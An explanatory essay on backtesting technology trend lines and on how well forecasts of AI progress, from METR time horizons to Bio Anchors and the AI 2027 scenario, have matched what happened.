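A backtest measures how far off an ordinary trend line tends to be, whereas counting past jumps shows only how often a trend breaks badly. In a backtest, forecasters give a forecasting method only the data up to a past date, then score its predictions against what happened next.

### How a backtest works

A backtest repeats five steps:

1. Choose a past date and hide all later data.
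2. Fit a trend line to the data that remain.
3. Extend the line to predict the hidden values.
4. Compare the predictions with what happened and record the errors.
5. Move the date forward and repeat.

Suppose a product cost $100, $80, $64 and $58 in four successive years. Someone who had only the first three prices would see a fall of 20% a year and predict $51 for the fourth, which is 12% too low. With the fourth price included, the average fall is 17% a year, and the forecast for the fifth year is $48.

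Hiding the later data matters because a flexible curve can fit the known points more closely than a straight line, including their random errors. Fitting those errors makes the curve's forecasts worse, which can be seen only by testing it on new data.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Most tests of this kind have used the costs of other technologies. Two formulas do best. In its general form, Moore's law states that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, from 1936, states that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

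$$p = B\,x^{-w}$$

Here *p* is the cost, *x* is the total number of units ever made, and *B* and *w* are constants.

Béla Nagy and colleagues compared Wright's law, Moore's law and several other formulas in 2013. According to their abstract, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law was a close second. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law predicted too low a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

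The two laws make nearly the same forecasts because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows as $e^{gt}$, Wright's law becomes $p = B e^{-wgt}$, which is Moore's law. For example, if each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20% and production grows 30% a year, the cost falls about 8% a year under either law. The forecasts differ only when production's growth rate changes. If it dropped to 5% a year, Wright's law would predict a fall in cost of 1.6% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 8%.

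### How fast errors grow

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how wide the error band around Moore's law should be. They assume that the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average amount μ plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*. The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage makes solar panels 10% more expensive than expected this year, the forecast for every later year is also 10% higher.

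A forecaster who estimates μ and *K* from the last *m* yearly changes, then predicts τ years ahead, should expect an average squared error of

$$K^2\,\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The τ in the brackets comes from future shocks. The term τ²/*m* comes from misjudging the slope, an error that matters more the further the line extends. The fraction in front allows for the difficulty of estimating *K* from a short record. Taking the square root gives the typical error as a multiple of *K*:

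| Years ahead | Record of 5 yearly changes | Record of 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used only five yearly changes for each forecast, which let them make more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were roughly twice the predicted size. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and the formula matched the data once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this.

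Their forecast for solar modules shows the size of the correction. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, after 33 years of data with μ at −0.10 and *K* at 0.15. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is therefore

$$0.82 \times e^{-1.7} \approx \$0.15$$

With so long a record, the fraction in front is almost 1, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is about

$$0.15 \times \sqrt{17 + 17^2/33} \approx 0.76$$

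Two standard deviations on either side give a band from 3 cents to 69 cents. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises the standard deviation to 1.03, and the band then runs from 2 cents to $1.18. On that basis, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

The backtest makes trend lines look more accurate than they should in one respect, because it leaves out technologies that a forecaster at the time could not have known to leave out. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became much more expensive.

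They also found that fast-improving technologies are less predictable. On average, *K* is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, so a technology that improves ten times as fast has shocks several times as large.

### Eight curves for AI progress

In April 2026, Epoch AI backtested trend lines for AI itself. It used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. For each one, it compared eight curves:

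| Curve | Assumption about the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Constant, with separate lines for reasoning models and other models |
| Piecewise line | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage every year |
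| Hyperbola | Rises towards infinity at a fixed date |

The analysts fitted each curve to the earliest models and scored its predictions for later ones. They repeated this, adding one more model to the fitted data each time, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. The first cut-off was January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. They measured errors at several forecast lengths, but before seeing the results they chose six months ahead as the main test.

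They also prepared the data in four ways and reached the same main conclusions each time. In one, they counted only models that set a record. In another, they drew a line between successive records and scored the curves day by day, so that a company couldn't seem to speed up just by releasing models more often.

The reasoning split gave the best forecasts overall on ECI, the time horizon and mathematics. Reasoning models started above the old trend line and then improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line did best on WeirdML, but that benchmark has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. This makes a change of slope hard to detect, so the result is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks.

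Epoch AI then checked whether the top-ranked curve depended on a few data points. It repeatedly removed either one model or a block covering a tenth of the days, and ranked the curves again. Several accelerating curves ranked above the original top curve often enough that Epoch AI could not rule them out. The evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular curve.

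The reasoning split also relies on hindsight. Nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models in June 2024, because the first major ones came out that September. The analysts included this curve in 2026 because they already knew that reasoning models had mattered. The split describes the period well, but its success doesn't show that a trend line could have predicted what happened.

### Why the shape is so hard to determine

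An exponential and a hyperbola have very different consequences, but they can look almost identical for years. Suppose the best ECI score is rising by 14 points a year, and that rate is itself rising by 7 points a year every year. Both curves can match these two numbers today. Measured from today's score, they give:

| Time | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years ago | −17.7 | −18.7 |
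| 1 year ago | −11.0 | −11.2 |
| 6 months from now | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 year from now | 18.2 | 18.7 |
| 2 years from now | 48 | 56 |
| 3 years from now | 97 | 168 |
| 4 years from now | 179 | Infinite |

Over the past two years, the curves differ by at most a point, and six months from now they differ by less than a tenth of a point. The 90% interval for a single model's score is several points wide, so a test at six months can't tell the curves apart. A test at two or three years could, but it needs a longer record. Only three non-overlapping six-month periods fit between June 2024 and April 2026.

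Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a natural unit, so a claim that AI is improving exponentially has no clear meaning. METR's trend, for example, is exponential in hours but a straight line in the logarithm of hours. Backtests can still test forecasts of when a model will first reach a given score, because changing the scale alters the shape of the curve but not that date.

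### METR's trend after publication

METR's time horizon trend offers a better test than a backtest because METR published it before most of the data existed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model in the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

In an updated version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. They also ran a kind of reverse backtest, fitting a trend to models from 2023 to 2025 without the shortest tasks, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019.

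Extending the line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a forecast for each later model:

| Model | Months later | Forecast, doubling every 7 months | Forecast, doubling every 4 months | Reported horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 1.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 2.6 hours | 6.0 hours | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19 | 5.5 hours | 22 hours | About 40 hours |

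The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the paper's authors. The comparison is rough because it starts from a single model and METR has since changed its tasks. Even so, the seven-month trend's predictions were too low every time, by a growing margin. For Opus 4.6, the prediction was below the bottom of METR's wide confidence interval.

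Early signs pointed to a faster trend. In Kwa and colleagues' data, models released in 2024 had a doubling time of 143 days, and OpenAI's o3 was significantly above the long-run line. By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. Greenblatt had thought an 8-hour horizon was possible by then because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, but progress sped up without a very large jump.

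A forecaster in early 2025 therefore had to choose between six years of data and one year. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts, as one would expect if a technology's average rate of improvement stays the same. AI's rate had changed, so the shorter record was the better guide in this case. But a forecaster who relies on a short record can mistake a temporary burst for a new trend, and the data available at the time could not show which it was.

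The steepest published curves fit new data poorly at first. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20. A reader replied that this was strong evidence against the curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. That curve reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025.

Cotra had the opposite experience in January 2026. The best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. After METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year. The figure of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra lies between the two guesses, though Astra came out in September and METR had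 changed its tasks by then.

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so the suite needed longer ones. The latest doubling time, about 3.6 months, relies on the longer tasks in the suite that Kinniment and colleagues described. The continued exponential trend therefore combines measurements from different sets of tasks, and part of any change in slope could come from the new tasks.

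The forecast for Opus 4.6 was too low by a factor of 4.6, only a little worse than the typical error we would expect if Farmer and Lafond's relation between speed and noise applied to time horizons. Doubling every seven months means a yearly growth rate of 1.19 in the natural logarithm, and at that speed the relation puts the noise, *K*, at about 0.92. With six years of data, the typical error one year ahead would then be a factor of 3.6. The comparison is loose because the relation comes from production costs that mostly fell far more slowly. But it suggests that anyone extending a trend this fast should have expected to be wrong by a factor of several within a year.

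### Whether the benchmark trend applies to real work

A trend line can predict benchmark scores well and still mislead people about what AI can do at work. This matters because forecasters rely heavily on METR's measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling that measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

METR has itself found large gaps between tests and practice. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real issues from software projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the projects' automatic tests. Reviewers examined 15 of its contributions and found that all of them needed more work before the projects could accept them. METR (2026) found that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to see and use a computer screen than on software tasks.

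Companies' models may also improve faster on METR's tasks than on other work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, a range that mattered a great deal for 2025 models. Most of those tasks were security contests or machine-learning engineering, which companies train for directly.

Naam measured the gap at 80% success by converting the ECI scores of OpenAI's and Google's models into METR horizons and dividing by the horizons implied by the companies' own records of AI use. The ratios were 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. For the curve in *AI 2027*, they were 111 and 114. Naam's other figures imply that the horizons from the companies' records were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the converted benchmark horizons were more than six hours.

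The conversion looks reasonable, although one of the three objections Naam lists from critics is that ECI may be the wrong measure to convert. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should have an 80% horizon of about 7 to 10 hours. That is at least as long as Naam's converted figure.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This could matter for a claim about the whole industry, but it can't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse on internal work than their benchmark scores imply.

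The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR's tasks all have solutions, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that can't be done or forget to mention a vital detail. If 15% of tasks were impossible regardless of length, a model with a 50% horizon of 128 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes would have to complete 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would fall to about 5 minutes, even though the model would be just as capable as before.

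There may be a similar effect in OpenAI's data. The 46% success rate that Udinmwen reports for research tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours. That is roughly ten times the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times on METR's tasks. At 50% success, the gap between benchmarks and internal work would be a factor of about 13 to 19 instead of 33. This assumes that the two internal figures count success in the same way.

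The estimates of human time may also differ. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' results matched the contractors' times. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who already know the code, a task rated at 12 minutes by OpenAI might be rated at one to four hours on METR's scale. The gap would then shrink from a factor of 33 to a factor of between 2 and 7.

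Other features of the internal data could widen the gap. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded, and excludes those with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If some of those successes count towards OpenAI's internal horizon, the agents' unaided horizon is even shorter.

Naam's broader point about the level still holds after these checks, since even a twofold to sevenfold gap is large. A 40-hour benchmark horizon isn't evidence that an agent can do a week of a researcher's work. But the size of the gap is much less certain than the figures of 33 and 41 make it seem.

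The claim that real-world ability is growing more slowly is weaker. METR gives every model in a suite the same tasks, but researchers choose new tasks for their agents every day. OpenAI says its researchers have been delegating longer and more complex work over time. If the tasks within each length also become harder, measured success can stay flat while the agents improve. OpenAI could test this by giving its older and newer models the same sample of past requests. On METR's tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks, but scores on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates.

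### Trend lines without a theory

The tests support using a trend line as a starting point for forecasts of a year or so, with a wide error band. Forecasters can use the line to judge whether a new model is ahead of the trend, and it can be more accurate than an expert's guess. Farmer and Lafond note that for decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three.

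A trend line can't show whether progress would continue if its causes changed. Moore's law and Wright's law predicted past data almost equally well because time and production rose together. In AI, training compute, spending, research staff and the use of AI agents have also risen together, so a line fitted to dates combines their effects. It doesn't show how much progress would slow if governments capped compute, or speed up if agents took over more research.

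The uncertainty grows quickly with distance. Suppose the best horizon was 40 hours in September 2026. The table shows when models would reach tasks that take a person a month or a year under three assumptions about what happens next:

| Assumption | One month of work (167 hours) | One year of work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| The gains from expanding reinforcement learning run out, and doublings take 7 months again | November 2027 | December 2029 |
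| The drivers keep growing as they have recently, and doublings take 3.6 months | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| AI speeds up AI research, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | April 2027 | January 2028 |

Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025 that models would be able to complete month-long tasks sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031. On these figures, even a return to the old pace would bring this forward to 2027. The second and third assumptions give the same month for the first milestone, so reaching it on time would not show whether AI research had begun to speed itself up. Direct evidence about the drivers, such as how companies divide their chips and how much research their agents complete, could show this sooner than the trend line.

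## How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

People's forecasts of AI progress have often been no more accurate than trend lines, even though people can use information that a trend line leaves out, such as plans for new data centres or signs that AI agents are speeding up research. Several projects have collected numerical predictions about AI since 2022, and enough of the target dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened.

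### How to score a forecast

Organisers can score a forecast only if the question has a definite answer by a set date. They then resolve the question, which means recording what happened under rules they fixed in advance. For yes-or-no questions, a common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

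Here $p_i$ is the stated probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey that included three questions about OpenAI's ratings of the risk from its models. Forecasters estimated the chance that each rating would rise, for cybersecurity, biological and similar weapons, and autonomous behaviour. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65% respectively, and all three ratings rose. This gives a Brier score of (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²)/3, or about 0.26, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25, although two of the three forecasts leaned the right way.

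Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is *q* but states *p* expects a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. For example, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a score of 0.21 if they state 70% and 0.30 if they state 100%.

Forecasters usually predict a quantity by giving a median and an interval. An 80% interval should contain the result about four times in five, but checking this takes many results. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster chose an easier and a harder task in each of five categories, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. Even if 80% was exactly right and the five easier tasks were independent, AI would do three or fewer of them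 about a quarter of the time.

Detailed scenarios need another measure because they describe a whole path. Lifland and Kokotajlo use a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means reality is on the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. For example, *AI 2027*, which came out in April 2025, projected company valuations reaching $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI was valued at that level in October, after six months, so the pace for valuations was about a third of the scenario's.

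### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant subject or superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve.

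Both groups had given low probabilities to what AI then achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

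If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the Brier scores are 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question.

The participants weren't cautious about technology in general, since they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and carbon removal, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon removal. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

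Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities.

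### The survey of forecasts for 2025

The survey that Epoch AI analysed came from the AI Digest, whose newsletter and social media posts attracted 421 forecasters. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They did much better than the tournament's participants on benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
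|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts matched the FrontierMath result in large part because of timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%, while people were still submitting forecasts. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score was already above the median of the earlier forecasts for the end of 2025. The later forecasters started from a much higher score and had to predict only the rest of the year.

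Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores matter.

The largest error was in forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave forecasters an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, when revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, so even with the right starting figure they would have forecast $19 billion at most.

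### The LEAP panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly over three years. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff at policy think tanks. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions.

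Some of those forecasts were out of date almost immediately. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model's score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

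A reader objected that the score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, the 95% interval around a score of 33% runs from about 12% to 62%. The experts still predicted slower progress than occurred, but the test is too small to show by how much.

The time-horizon forecasts reveal more about what people were assuming. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest measured at that point was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. Both imply a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original trend. Doubling every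 four months would have given 6.4 hours.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model two weeks before the survey opened, so part of the apparent leap came from a delay in measurement. A forecaster who checked which models METR had not yet tested would have had good reason to forecast a longer horizon.

The panel's longer-term views changed slowly. Its members rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert still expected artificial general intelligence around 2050, if it arrives this century.

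### Famous problems in mathematics

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the future of AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). For many milestones, each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Analysts fit a curve to each set of answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) warns in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment, so a median year from such a survey is less precise than it looks.

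One forecast from the December 2024 survey was far too late, whichever curve is used. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the survey covered more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026. AI also helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November.

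The LEAP experts seem to have come closer. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. But if the chance is the same every year, 60% over 15 years is only about 6% a year. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, so a forecast based on that rate would also have been low.

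Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the change, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had expected. Superforecasters were the least accurate, and both they and the public expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, though Todd thinks only slightly, because what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

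That range is wider than it seems. If a development predicted to take six months takes 18, the pace multiplier is a third, and the same proportional error would be serious in a forecast for 2035. Leaders' public remarks are also vaguer than survey answers, so it is easier to count a near miss as a success.

In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score passed his 2026 figure a year early, reaching 40%, and by September 2026 it was 94%, close to his 2030 forecast. He made five formal forecasts. Three results were within his intervals or on course to be, and in the other two cases he predicted much slower progress than occurred.

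Todd gives two main reasons for the errors. In early 2025, it wasn't clear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between it and the old trend. The faster trend continued. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

The second mistake matters a lot on FrontierMath. Log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, measure steady progress better than percentages do. On that scale, a straight line from 2% in late 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025 reaches nearly 90% by September 2026. Two points are a weak basis for a forecast, but this one would have been more accurate than almost everyone's.

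### The first models built on drivers

Some forecasters predict each driver of AI progress separately, then calculate the resulting capability. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, Bio Anchors, is the best-known early attempt. It used several comparisons from biology to estimate how much effective compute would be needed to match the human brain, then estimated how fast developers would get it. The median date for reaching that amount was around 2050. Davidson's 2023 version added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the date to 2043.

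Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a later review by John Crox to find the error. Both models predicted spending on chips and the price of computation fairly well. But they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, while Epoch AI estimates that efficiency tripled every year. Because of this and some smaller errors, they predicted that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

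Errors in a growth rate compound. Effective compute takes about 22 years to increase by a factor of a trillion if it grows 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold a year. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, its predicted date moved to 2030.

Cotra relied mainly on one study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for more general AI, and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input. The correction is still uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely and some of the measured gain depends on scale.

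### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* described how AI systems might take over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, more data had raised the estimate to about 75%. In August, the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

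The February average covered very different results:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, when the scenario had 85%.
- METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasters' own model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.
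- The speed-up of AI research from AI was far behind, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large it was at the start.

Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories also changes the result, to a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that method a worse guide.

A discussion on the blog Second Thoughts raised the stronger objection that the speed-up of AI research had reached only 17% of its predicted level, and that the 65% figure came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. The criticism is fair because the scenario's later events all depend on AI speeding up research. The reply was that revenue, which does reflect usefulness, had since passed the prediction. By September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the largest company in the scenario.

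FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped with the scenario's forecasts, expected from the start that the events would come much later, because real experiments take weeks or months to give results. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace is slower than the scenario predicted but much faster than FutureSearch expected.

In the scenario, the takeover of research begins 21 months after publication and ends after about 32. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after about 49, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that every later stage is delayed in the same proportion, which was doubtful in February, when the driver of the later stages was the furthest behind.

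### The AI Futures Model

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Faster progress soon moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

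In August 2026, the group began using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, as its preferred guide. In the simple version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every *d* months:

$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20, at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI tools. The doubling applies to the uplift minus 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would have moved the date up to late 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

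Three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right, AI was making the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the group's most aggressive, there had been less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

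They haven't settled on an explanation, and their preliminary analysis considers both wrong inputs and flaws in the model's structure. But they infer that each additional ECI point must recently have been adding more to research speed than earlier points did. The model may therefore have been roughly right about capability but wrong about how useful it would be to researchers.

Some of the forecast's weaknesses were visible beforehand. In August, Halstead noted that the model's input data hadn't changed since December 2025 and didn't properly account for a rumoured pretraining overhang, which might make progress faster than the trend in 2026. The forecast also didn't track research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, although in early results Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on one test of it.

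The group then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, meaning AI so good that a company would choose it over the best human research team working without AI:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research is automated | Late 2027 |
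| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

All the forecasters in the group now expect this system in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The last method in the table is the most fragile because, if fewer than 4% of simulations match what happened, the forecast depends on a few unusual runs, and a structural flaw in the model would affect them too. Suppose someone trusted this model and a cruder one equally, and the cruder one gave such a speed-up a 30% chance. Seeing the speed-up should reduce their trust in the first model from 50% to about 12%. But METR's estimate is also uncertain, so the 4% forecast may be less wrong than it seems.

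Agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose their inputs and the methods relied on overlapping evidence. In August, three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence, but the group was revising its forecast within three months.

Other forecasters reacted differently to the same report. Davidson also said that AI was speeding up research much more than he had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and argued that many people were only correcting their earlier failure to update. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thought they were updating too quickly. The report is about automating AI research, but going from there to AI that beats experts at everything may depend on collecting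 data in other fields.

### Where the errors came from

Most of the better forecasts assumed that the faster trend since 2024 would last. Todd's forecast of a 6-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every four months, and it appears to be on course. Forecasters could assume the trend would last without knowing which driver was responsible, so someone who credited reasoning models could have made the same forecast as someone who credited computing power.

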